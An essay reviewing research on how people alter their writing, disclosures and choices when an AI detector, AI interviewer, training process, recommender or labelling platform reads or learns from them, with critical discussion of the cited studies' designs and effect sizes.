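Many students worry about false accusations. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,373 students in Britain, commissioned by Studiosity, a company that sells support services for students. In the survey, 52 percent of students named being wrongly accused of cheating as a source of stress, and 75 percent of those who used AI felt stressed about detectors wrongly flagging their work. Times Higher Education's *AI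 'double-edged sword' increases anxiety among students* (2026) describes a separate YouGov survey of more than 1,200 Australian students, whose concerns also included groundless accusations. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) found that high school students on Reddit discussed detectors more often than teachers did, and that some feared a false result before they had ever received one.

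These sources measure worry, while evidence that students change their writing comes mostly from individual accounts. A parent writing for Techdirt (2026) describes what a child did after school software rated the child's essay as 18 percent AI-written. The child spent an afternoon removing words and testing sentences one at a time. Replacing "devoid" with "without" brought the score down to zero.

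Older students describe similar habits. Das (2026), a high school student in New York, wrote that he "dumbed down" his own paper to avoid a false allegation. In The Cord's *AI Suspicion Shapes Student Writing Habits at Laurier University*, a student who likes semicolons wonders how long she will feel comfortable using them, and an English major says he is more hesitant to experiment. In two cases from Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, software meant to discourage AI use led honest students to use more of it. Both were students of Dadland Maye, a writing instructor. One had always written her own work but began running drafts through AI tools to see whether a detector would flag them. The other subscribed to several AI services after a false accusation, to learn how detection works.

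The accounts agree with one another, but they can't show how common the habit is, because journalists and campaigners look for students with a grievance. A school could find out by telling some randomly chosen classes that a detector will read their essays, then comparing the vocabulary and sentence structure of those essays with essays from other classes.

Simplifying may not even protect the student. The word-by-word method worked for the child with the Vonnegut essay because the child could test each change on the school's own software. A student who has to guess which detector a teacher uses can't do that, and the results from Park and colleagues suggest that an edit that gets an essay past one detector may cause another to flag it. If the teacher also grades with an LLM, the polish that earns a better mark could also make the essay look as if a chatbot wrote it.

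## What people disclose to AI survey interviewers

Survey respondents usually have less reason to please an AI reader than students, who can lose marks if an AI detector flags their work. But respondents may still reveal more or less to an AI than they would to a person. Most research on this uses AI interviewers, which are programs that ask questions and respond to the answers by text or voice.

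People play down drinking, debt or depression partly because the interviewer might disapprove. They may not expect disapproval from a program, so *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, suggests using them for subjects such as money and sexuality. But an AI interviewer usually leaves a transcript of answers that a human interviewer might forget. Respondents can't know how long it will be kept, who will search it or what a later program might infer from it. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, warn that AI agents with web search make it easy to work out who gave a detailed interview. People might therefore tell an AI more about some things and less about others, for example by admitting to heavy drinking but leaving out the name of their employer.

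### Computers before chatbots

Researchers were comparing computer questionnaires with interviews and paper forms long before chatbots existed. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 studies from 1969 to 1994, covering 100 measures, and found that people disclosed more on a computer. The effect was smaller, though still present, in the more recent studies, and the paper attributes the decline partly to changes in computer interfaces. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, quotes the earlier paper's explanation for the greater disclosure, which includes "the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer", an impression few people would have of a chatbot today.

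Comparing paper and computer forms shows the effect of the computer itself, because neither involves an interviewer. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* pooled 460 such comparisons, covering 125,672 people. People reported more socially undesirable behaviour on a computer, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and they took the survey individually. However, another meta-analysis, of 61 studies from 1967 to 1997, found almost no overall difference in how much people distorted their answers to look good. On scales designed to detect that distortion, people distorted less on a computer, particularly when they were alone and could go back to earlier answers. Since both analyses found larger differences when people answered alone, privacy may matter more than the computer itself.

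Most of these computers only stored answers, so respondents had little reason to think a machine was judging them. Researchers also usually assumed that people who disclosed more were answering more honestly. This is reasonable for behaviour people are ashamed of, but the researchers rarely had records to check the answers against.

### Who people think is listening

In a 2014 paper, Gratch and colleagues varied what people believed about the interviewer. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview with an animated woman on a screen, who nodded, expressed sympathy and asked about topics such as sleep. They told some participants that artificial intelligence controlled her, and others that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person controlled her in some sessions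 and a program did in others.

People who thought the interviewer was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation than people who thought a person controlled her, averaging 16.54 compared with 18.61. They also scored lower on impression management, at 56.29 compared with 59.76. The paper gives a standardised difference of 0.37 for impression management and 0.75 for fear, but its other statistics imply about 0.39 for fear, so both effects are fairly small. Whether a person or a program actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either score.

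The evidence is weaker than the randomised design suggests. The researchers analysed only 154 people, partly because they excluded anyone who later answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. The people who believed that a program controlled it may differ from those who believed that a person did. Both results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and both came from questionnaires completed after the interview. A journal article by the same team provides some evidence about the interviews themselves. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, people disclosed more openly when they thought they were talking only to a computer.

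In effect, the experiment tested the removal of an audience. The researchers described the AI as software that chose suitable replies, and did not say that it would assess anyone. People in the other group had a stranger watching them, and one complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Someone who learns that a program is scoring their voice for signs of depression might feel just as closely watched.

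Any benefit may also fade. Gratch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's answers became more flattering the longer they talked to a virtual human, but less flattering the longer they used a text-based system. People may come to care what an interviewer with a face thinks of them.

### Follow-up questions from a chatbot

Current AI interviewers can also ask follow-up questions about a person's last answer. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves ordinary web surveys. The team, from NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,800 people in July 2024 about national problems, the economy, news sources and their jobs. One randomly chosen group got no follow-up questions. In a second group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. In a third, it asked for more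 detail or a clearer answer.

Requests for more detail made answers to the two opinion questions more specific. Compared with the group that got no follow-up, the share of answers that human coders judged specific was about 50 percentage points higher, and the share in which they found an explanation was about 35 points higher. The coders read the first answer together with the reply to the follow-up, so much of the gain comes from asking twice. Answers did not become more relevant or complete. The average interview took six minutes instead of three, and the first follow-up question made an extra 2 to 3 percent of people drop out.

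People agreed too readily when the chatbot asked them to confirm how it had categorized their answers. On a question about the reasons for their view of the economy, they accepted 96 percent of the categories it proposed, while human coders who checked a sample of 100 answers agreed with only 67 percent. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes whatever the question. Some of the gap could arise because respondents know what they meant by a short answer, while coders have to guess. But respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, while coders thought it was right for 10 to 40 percent of answers, depending on the question. A survey firm that treats a respondent's "yes" as proof that its program categorized the answer correctly will overestimate the program's accuracy.

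This experiment compares ways of asking questions. It can't show how an AI reader affects frankness, because all three groups used the same chat platform and had agreed that they might interact with an AI.

In a smaller study of bot-led interviews, *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), some participants said they felt less social pressure and shared more, while others saw no need to elaborate when no one was listening. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers." A researcher who looked only at the length of answers could mistake this lack of effort for guardedness.

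People also tend to like AI interviewers. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), who knew that they were talking to an AI, rated it above the middle of the scale for politeness, clarity, impartiality and compassion, though compassion scored lower than the other three. These ratings suggest that people were comfortable, but comfortable people can still withhold information.

### Opinions that change in the explaining

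An interview can also change what people think. Austin, Hohe and colleagues surveyed 2,243 American adults in December 2024 for *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (2025), a preliminary draft led from Ohio State University. They asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. One group only chose answers from a seven-point scale. A second did the same and then answered a fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" A third chose an answer and then discussed it with an AI, which the researchers had told to ask at most three follow-up questions. A fourth talked to the AI before choosing, and a fifth only talked to the AI.

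People who talked to the AI wrote about 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs than people who answered the fixed question. Their answers were more than twice as long. They also gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. The AI interviews took much longer for the same $3 payment, but participants were almost as satisfied.

The researchers asked the two scale questions again later in the survey, after questions about personality and politics. The table compares people who had explained their first answer with people who had not. The shift towards the extremes is the average change in an answer's distance from the middle of the scale, which could range from −3 to 3.

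| Follow-up to the first answer | Extra people who changed their answer (immigration / tariffs) | Extra shift towards the extremes (immigration / tariffs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed "why" question | 6 / 3 percentage points | 0.057 / 0.024 |
| AI interview | 13 / 8 percentage points | 0.064 / 0.045 |

The shifts towards the extremes are tiny. On immigration, the fixed question, which simply asked for a reason and involved no argument or flattery, had nearly the same effect as the conversation with the AI. The two estimates for the fixed question are also compatible with no effect, so the experiment can't establish that the AI polarised people more than the fixed question did. The university's own summary, IDEA at The Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), still attributes the polarisation to the conversation with the AI.

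The AI interview led more people to change their answers than the fixed question did. It also made them explain themselves at greater length, which may have contributed to the difference, and no group had an equally long conversation with a person. The AI's own behaviour could also have contributed. Austin and colleagues used a language model to check the transcripts, and it flagged the AI for correcting respondents in about 6 percent of interviews and for pushing back against their views in about 5 percent. On closer reading, many of the cases flagged as pushback were harmless requests for examples.

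Reactivity in an AI interview can therefore mean two different things. A person may give an adapted answer, presenting the same opinion differently because of who is reading, so the survey records the opinion wrongly. Or the person may form a firmer or different opinion while looking for reasons. The survey may then record the new opinion accurately, but that opinion no longer represents people who were never interviewed.

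The polarisation looks more like a change of opinion than an attempt to please the AI. People trying to please it would presumably all move towards the position they thought it favoured, but these respondents moved away from the middle in both directions. They also gave their second answer on an ordinary survey page after the conversation had ended. Neither point is conclusive, because people who have just typed out their reasons may want to look consistent, and the researchers did not ask again on another day.

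The results for the group that talked to the AI first are harder to interpret. Its members supported the immigration proposal by 0.35 points more on the seven-point scale than people who had not yet discussed it, while the two groups' views on tariffs were about the same. They may have thought that an AI would favour a welcoming answer. They may equally have come to like the proposal more as they thought about what to require of immigrants, since the lack of a criminal record was among the most common reasons supporters gave. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask some people to explain their views to either an AI or a person, and tell others only that an AI or a person would read their answers. If explaining changes opinions, the change should appear with both kinds of reader and persist in a private survey some weeks later. If people are adapting their answers to the reader,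 the change should depend on who the reader is and disappear in the private survey.

### Hanging up on an AI

People who distrust an AI interviewer can also refuse to talk to it. In *AI Telephone Surveying*, Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025) had an AI call 104 members of an American survey panel in April 2025. It identified itself as an AI at the start of each call. Of the 70 people who picked up, 29 hung up during the introduction, 11 stopped partway through, and 30 finished.

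Those 11 are 27 percent of the people who began the questions. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that built the AI, cite an older study in which 24 percent of people broke off calls with recorded menus, compared with 2 percent of calls with human interviewers. But the comparison is unfair because some of the AI's calls were very long. Of the people who began the full 123-question version, 43 percent gave up, and fewer people abandoned a shorter version with 46 questions.

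The test was small, and no human interviewer called a similar group with the same questions, so nobody knows how many of the 29 objected to the AI and how many were just busy. The panel members had all chosen to take surveys by phone and had not opted out of automated ones, so the general public might hang up more often. If the most suspicious people refuse to take part, those who remain will seem franker than the population as a whole, and the survey firm may wrongly credit the AI with making people open up.

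Marlar and Leon, in *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, describe much larger pilots now under way, with more than half a million call attempts in seven languages. Gallup has yet to establish whether people answer an AI caller as they would a human caller or as they would a form they fill in themselves. Marlar and Leon note that an AI may fail to reduce social desirability bias if it sounds convincingly human. Improving the voice could then make people less frank, even if it keeps more of them on the line. Leybzon and colleagues found that more people stayed on the line after engineers made the AI's speech smoother, although the two rounds of calls also differed in other ways.

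### Too little caution about privacy

Li and colleagues had a chatbot interview 188 people about their use of AI in job interviews, including uses they had hidden. Many participants revealed names, employers, places and dates that the research didn't need. If people worried about permanent records, we would expect them to give AI interviewers fewer identifying details.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One group submitted the transcript unchanged, another could edit it freely, and the third could edit it with help from an AI that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer wording, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". People who had the AI's help removed 41.2 percent of the identifying details. Among those who edited freely, the number of identifying details rose by 2.6 percent because some people added information. Only 23 percent of the free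 editors reduced their identifying details, compared with 71 percent of those who had help. Yet the groups reported similar feelings of control over their privacy.

Even people who removed details did not seem to distrust the researchers much. Everyone who could edit their transcript also agreed to share the original, although they could have refused without losing pay. They may not have noticed how much they had revealed until something drew their attention to it.

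The results do contain a hint that some people were guarded. After editing, messages contained an average of 0.107 identifying details in the group with AI help and 0.259 in the free-editing group. Working back from the percentage changes, the averages before editing were roughly 0.18 and 0.25. The people with AI help knew from the start that an AI would check their transcript for private information, so they may have been more careful during the interview. But this calculation is rough, each group had only about 60 people, and the difference could be due to chance. Expecting a privacy check also makes people think about privacy, which merely expecting an AI to analyse their opinions may not do.

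### The missing experiment

In the cleanest test of how AI scrutiny affects disclosure, researchers would tell only some survey respondents that an AI will analyse their written answers, and keep everything else the same. No published experiment seems to have done this. Existing experiments change the interviewer, the follow-up questions or the audience, any of which can affect answers even if respondents don't think about how an AI will read them.

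The test would be cheap to run. Everyone would fill in the same web form with no interviewer. The form would tell a random third of them that an AI will analyse their answers, tell another third that a researcher will, and not tell the rest who will. It would need some sensitive questions whose answers the researchers could check, such as whether someone voted or has an unpaid fine. Otherwise they could not tell whether a group that admitted more was being more honest or just less careful.

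The result would matter for ordinary surveys too, because researchers already use AI to read what people write. Austin and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons people gave, including those from the group that answered only the fixed question and never talked to an AI. Such respondents may assume that a person will read their answers, or that nobody will. If telling them about the AI changes what they write, new answers will no longer be comparable with those from earlier surveys, even if the questions stay the same.

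### When answers have consequences

An AI interviewer can reduce the embarrassment of an answer but not its consequences. Suppose someone admits to a problem only if the benefit (B) is greater than the shame of telling the listener (S) plus the harm they expect from what others do with the answer (H). If B = 3, S = 2 and H = 2, then S + H is 4, and the person says nothing to a human interviewer. If a machine reduces S to 0.5, S + H falls to 2.5 and the person admits the problem. But if the answer goes on an official record and H rises to 4, the person stays silent with either interviewer.

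American service members returning from deployment fill in an official form about their mental health, and may fear losing a posting or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared this form with an anonymous version and with a virtual interviewer. Out of three possible symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 24 National Guard members back from Afghanistan reported an average of 0.25 on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous form and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer.

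Twenty-four people are too few to conclude from the small gap between the two forms that consequences hardly matter. Lucas and colleagues cite a larger study in which service members reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms on anonymous forms. The virtual interviewer's advantage is also uncertain, because it asked people to describe, for example, any recent occasions when they had felt jumpy, while the forms asked differently worded yes-or-no questions. In a second study, with 126 current and former service members and the same wording for both, the averages were 1.21 for the virtual interviewer and 1.05 for the anonymous form, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clearer among people with milder symptoms, at 0.53 compared with 0.17. But everyone filled in the anonymous form first, so they had already had time to think about their symptoms when the interviewer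 asked.

Job applicants are rewarded for the right answer, so they have a reason to change even answers that carry no shame. In experiments by Goergen and colleagues, for example, applicants played down how intuitive they were when their answers went to an AI. A survey with a fixed payment offers no such reward, so an AI interviewer should mainly make people more open about stigmatised behaviour and less willing to put effort into their answers, with little strategic responding. If the answers began to affect someone's insurance, benefits or career, people should respond more like job applicants.

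None of the experiments with virtual interviewers tested using one to fill in the military's official form. Lucas and colleagues assured the service members that nobody would observe the conversation and that the recordings would stay within the research team. The same interviewer would still have a sympathetic manner if the military used it for the form, but without that assurance, service members who feared for their careers would have the same reason to stay silent as before.

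## Answers given in order to influence the AI being trained

The service members had reason to worry about what other people would do with their answers. People may also change their answers to influence what an AI learns from them and how it behaves later. This too is strategic responding, even though nobody is scoring the answers. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

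To study this motive, the researchers used the ultimatum game, in which two players split a sum of money, in this case $10. One player proposes a split. If the other player, the responder, accepts it, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants responded to offers from other people and from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers, and told the others nothing about training. Across the experiments, people who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the others did.

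The 2023 paper describes two such experiments. Each participant played 24 rounds, with offers of $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. In the training groups, a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded people in every round that an AI was learning from them. The first experiment had 213 participants, and those in the training group expected to face the AI in a later session. They rejected more unfair offers than the control group but accepted fair ones about as often. The reported test statistics imply a standardised difference (d) of about 0.36 for the unfair offers.

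The second experiment added a group who learned that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face it themselves. Both groups' differences from the control group were larger than the difference in the first experiment (d of roughly 0.6 to 0.7). Both also rejected more offers of $4, which the researchers classed as fair.

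Whether an offer came from a person or from the AI made no detectable difference. But in another experiment, described in The European's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI*, people were more willing to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human. So an AI partner may make people more willing to accept a bad offer, even though knowing that an AI will learn from their response makes them less willing.

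### What the rejections cost

In the 2023 experiments, at least, fairness cost players a few cents, not the "few bucks" mentioned in the university's account. The researchers picked one round at random and paid each participant 5 percent of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and nothing otherwise. Assuming that each amount was offered equally often, unfair offers averaged $2 and made up half the rounds. Someone who rejected all of them had a one-in-two chance of losing 10 cents, or an average loss of 5 cents.

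People who expected to face the AI later could hope to get back the money they gave up to train it. The bonus rate in the follow-up session was 15 percent, so if the AI learned to offer $5 instead of $2, the chosen round would pay 75 cents instead of 30. This could explain the results of the first experiment without any concern for fairness, but it can't explain why people gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet.

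The small stakes still limit what the result shows. Treiman and colleagues cite research in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake, and they don't know whether anyone would pay a substantial sum to make an AI fairer.

### Whether people meant to influence the AI

Reminding people in every round that an AI is learning from them may also make them feel watched. The researchers therefore removed the webcam picture in one experiment, and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, a St. Louis Post-Dispatch article republished by Government Technology. This rules out the picture as the only cause, but people who know their choices are training data may feel observed even without one.

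TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would face the AI after they had trained it. They behaved much like the other training groups. This fits poorly with the idea that people wanted to help whoever met the AI next, unless they imagined someone using it outside the study. It also counts against another explanation in the 2023 paper, that people train an AI for others because they expect others to do the same for them.

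Hearing about training may simply have reminded people how they thought the game should be played. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Kool suggested in the university's account that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

Participants also had to rely on lay beliefs about how the AI would learn. An AI that tries to maximise its own earnings should respond to rejections by offering more. But the researchers point out that it could equally have been learning to minimise the participant's earnings, in which case it might repeat the offers people reject. Rejecting an unfair offer is therefore a sensible way to teach fairness only under some learning rules.

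In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested whether the change was deliberate by reversing what the AI learned. In three experiments, people trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make to it in a later session. Those who expected to make the offers themselves would have earned the most by accepting unfair offers during training, both immediately and later, because the AI would have learned to accept little. But people rejected unfair offers, which the researchers took as a sign that participants relied more on intuition.

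The result is good evidence that people weren't calculating how to earn the most. It is weaker evidence that they weren't deliberating at all, because someone who thought carefully and wanted the AI to reject unfair offers would have made the same choices.

### Behaviour that outlasts the training

In the 2024 paper, the researchers invited participants to play again two or three days later and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session, which lasted only about five minutes, still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not.

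Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual. Five minutes is a short time to form a habit, though. People may instead have settled on a rule, such as rejecting anything under $4, and seen no reason to change it. They may also have wanted to be consistent. But in the self-description experiment by Goergen and colleagues, people's answers shifted when the assessor changed, even though they had answered the same questions days before. Perhaps people revise a description of themselves more readily than a rule about fairness.

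Whatever the cause, this persistence makes ordinary behaviour harder to measure. If the same people repeated the task without training the AI, the earlier session might still affect their choices. For an undistorted comparison, a developer would need people who had never trained the AI.

### People who read the notice and people who don't

Participants in the earlier experiments almost certainly knew that they were training an AI. Outside a laboratory, this information is more likely to appear in a consent notice that few people read. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied this situation in *Opting In?*. In their first experiment, they varied whether people could choose to take part in AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading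 it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

A second experiment compared brief notices with detailed ones. People spent about as long reading both kinds, and the effects on their choices were similar. A company should therefore not expect a shorter notice to affect behaviour any less, provided people read it.

People chose whether to read the information, so the readers may have differed from the others to begin with. Someone who takes the trouble to find out how their data will affect future participants may also be more likely to reject unfair offers. The earlier experiments make it likely that the information had some effect of its own, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. To measure that effect, researchers could offer everyone a notice, include the information about AI training in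 only half of the notices, and compare the readers in each half.

Even if all the difference comes from who chooses to read, the dataset will contain two groups who behave differently. Suppose 20 percent of users read the notice, and readers reject 70 percent of $3 offers while everyone else rejects 50 percent. The combined rejection rate is 54 percent, which matches neither group's rate. If the company then makes the notice more prominent and 60 percent of users read it, the combined rate could rise to 62 percent. An analyst who didn't know about the redesign might conclude the public had become less tolerant of unfair offers.

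The company can't correct for this unless it has recorded who read the notice. A record of who agreed to the training would not help, because many people agree without reading. Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and obtain consent, so datasets that mix answers from people who did and didn't read the notice may become more common.

### Training a recommendation system

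People who use music and video services have a more direct reason to influence an algorithm, because it chooses what they hear or see next. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that she got the idea for her research from her habit of swiping quickly past videos so that social media would show her fewer like them.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe this behaviour with a simple model. A naive user responds to each recommendation in whatever way is most enjoyable at the time. A strategic user chooses responses that make the total enjoyment as large as possible:

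total enjoyment = U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Here Z is the item recommended at each step, B is what the user does with it, U is how much the user enjoys the result, and T is the number of recommendations. The user's behaviour at each step affects both how much they enjoy that item and which items are recommended later.

Suppose a user gets 1 point from watching a cat video and none from skipping it. The user believes that watching will fill the feed with cat videos worth 0.4 points each, while skipping will keep a mixed feed worth 0.6 points per video. If ten more videos follow, watching gives 1 + 10 × 0.4 = 5 points and skipping gives 10 × 0.6 = 6, so a strategic user skips a video they would have enjoyed. If only three more follow, watching gives 2.2 points and skipping gives 1.8, so the user watches it.

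The researchers tested the model on 657 people using a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. After a warm-up session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the songs could not explain differences in behaviour.

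People told that likes and dislikes mattered used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that listening time mattered. Promising people recommendations also changed their behaviour on almost every measure.

A participant might press a button more often simply because the researchers had just mentioned it. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain their results, because promising people recommendations also had an effect, and that promise did not tell anyone which buttons to press. But if people were using the information about likes or listening time to get better songs, one would expect it to matter more to those who had been promised recommendations, and the researchers found no significant sign of this. They suggest that some people may adjust to an algorithm out of habit, even when they will get nothing from it.

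In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described behaving strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. The survey question gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted some people to recall or overstate it.

### Whether this is distortion

Someone who skips a song they enjoy misleads the service about whether they like it, but the skip may accurately reflect what they want in their feed. Similarly, in the ultimatum experiments, a person who would normally accept $3 but rejects it when training an AI gives a false picture of their usual behavior. The rejection may still accurately reflect what they think an AI should offer.

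An example shows what each view gets right. Suppose an AI makes offers to earn as much as possible, and learns either from ordinary responders or from people who know they are training it.

| | Ordinary responders | People training the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share who accept $3 | 80% | 60% |
| Share who accept $4 | 90% | 90% |
| AI's average earnings from offering $3 | $5.60 | $4.20 |
| AI's average earnings from offering $4 | $5.40 | $5.40 |

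The AI would offer $3 if it learned from ordinary responders, but $4 if it learned from the people training it. After learning from the people training it, the AI will overestimate how many ordinary responders would reject $3, and will earn 20 cents less per round with them than it could have. The data are distorted for the AI's owner, but the responders' average earnings rise from $2.40 to $3.60, which is presumably what the people training it wanted.

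The same data can therefore be suitable for deciding how an AI should treat people even if it doesn't accurately predict what they do. Some systems have to do both. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and that the resulting car could be dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. The car needs accurate data about what other drivers do, even if everyone agrees that it should drive more carefully than they do.

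Adapted choices may also not show what people think an AI should do. People may exaggerate, for example by rejecting $3 that they consider acceptable because they suspect that others are training the AI to be too generous to itself. Such a choice reflects neither their behaviour nor their standard. It is also hard to separate behaviour from standards because people still applied the stricter standard to their own choices after training, when no AI was learning from them. And people disagree about fairness in most settings outside a game. Treiman and colleagues mention the allocation of kidneys, where people may give priority to the patient who has waited longest, the youngest or the one in most urgent need. An AI that learned from such choices would reflect the standards of the people who made the effort to influence it.

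A direct test would ask people to play the game privately and, separately, to write down the lowest offer they think an AI should make. If their choices while training an AI were closer to that written standard than their private choices were, that would support the view that they were trying to teach the AI how to behave.

Preference labels, which record which of two replies a person thinks is better, can be read in the same two ways. A labeller who enjoys flattery may still mark down a flattering reply because they think a chatbot should be honest. Whether that label is correct depends on whether the developer wants to know which reply people enjoy or how they think a chatbot should behave. Labellers who are asked only to choose the "better" reply can't tell which of these the developer wants. Clearer instructions would help with that, but they wouldn't stop labellers from exaggerating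 to move the model toward their own preferences, a problem that researchers have studied mathematically.

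## How AI now checks the people who supply training feedback

Labellers who want to influence a model also have to satisfy whoever pays them. AI developers buy much of their human feedback from companies that hire contractors, and some of these companies use AI to interview applicants or check the contractors' work.

### Getting hired

Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’*, reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. They use detailed rubrics to grade how well an AI does tasks such as drafting a legal brief.

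Before labelling anything, an applicant for this work talks for about 20 minutes to an AI, which asks questions about the role and then evaluates the answers. Mercor calls this its "standard and only method for screening candidates" in *AI Interview*, a help page for applicants. Staff review the interview afterwards, according to Angelo.

A good interview with Mercor can help a person get considered for later jobs. Mercor's matching system presents people to hiring teams as prequalified when their interview performance, test results, skills and availability fit a job.

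Applicants may emphasise their logic in Mercor's AI interview, as participants did in experiments by Goergen and colleagues. But the labels would be affected more if the interview favoured people who share the AI's tastes. The labellers as a group would then lean towards those tastes from the start, even if each answered honestly. Mercor could check this by comparing the labels of people who did very well in the interview with those of people who only just passed.

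### Ratings, reasons and timers

Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist, rated chatbot replies for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. She worked mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised conversations and scoring the replies against a rubric. If a user had asked for a cover letter, for example, she checked whether the reply used the right experience and tone.

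Some projects also ask workers to explain their judgments in writing, and companies don't want a chatbot to write the explanations. Under Mercor's *LLM Usage* policy, workers may use an LLM to correct their grammar but not to assess responses. Mercor warns them that fully rewritten answers "may be readily identified as artificial". Workers can't tell from this warning whether a person or a detector will check their answers, and they may simplify their explanations to be safe, as some students do with essays. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* is stricter and forbids using an LLM even to refine ideas for prompts.

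Programs also check work in progress. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. A timer records working time, and on some projects people who run out of time earn nothing for the task. One American spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The worker fixed one but could not identify the other, and stood to lose all the pay. The flags may have come from simple rules rather than an LLM, but the worker still had to satisfy a program before time ran out.

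Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* policy allows the company to reduce or take back pay, particularly when monitoring finds non-working time, unauthorised help or misuse of tools. The company can also remove people from projects or suspend their accounts. Mercor's *Project Offboarding* page lists substandard work as another reason for removal.

Workers don't always know what they are being judged on, so they may have to guess what to avoid. Josh Dzieza, who spoke to dozens of these workers for The Verge, describes each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics" in a passage quoted by Longreads. An Outlier worker in India who compared answers from two AI models told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended their account for a breach of policy, paid them nothing and gave no proper explanation.

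Poor working conditions make it more tempting to give whatever answer will pass. Someone who has ten minutes to compare two long answers, but needs twenty to check the facts, will have to choose on some other basis. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87 percent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented.

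### How PrivacyAlign checked its annotators

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes one project's checks in detail. The researchers wanted to teach AI agents which private information people think is appropriate to share. They paid annotators on Prolific £10 an hour, and each annotator compared six pairs of messages. For one pair, a healthcare administrator had asked an assistant to email a school about a boy's eye test, and one draft also mentioned that his mother had lost her job.

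People saw only the pairs of messages that three LLM judges had already approved. All three judges had to agree that both messages were sensible and that at least one leaked private information, and at least two had to agree on which message was better.

Annotators marked whether each message leaked something private or left out something relevant, chose the one they preferred, and gave a reason of at least 12 words. The software warned them about apparent contradictions, such as preferring the only message they had marked as leaking, and about saving an answer in under 90 seconds. They could dismiss these warnings.

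Annotators saw an AI-generated comparison only after they had submitted their judgement. It listed the information in each message and the differences between them, without judging what was private. Annotators could then revise their labels and their reasons. Someone who had overlooked the mother's job loss in a long email could correct the mistake. But even a neutral list can influence people, because it draws attention to the details it includes.

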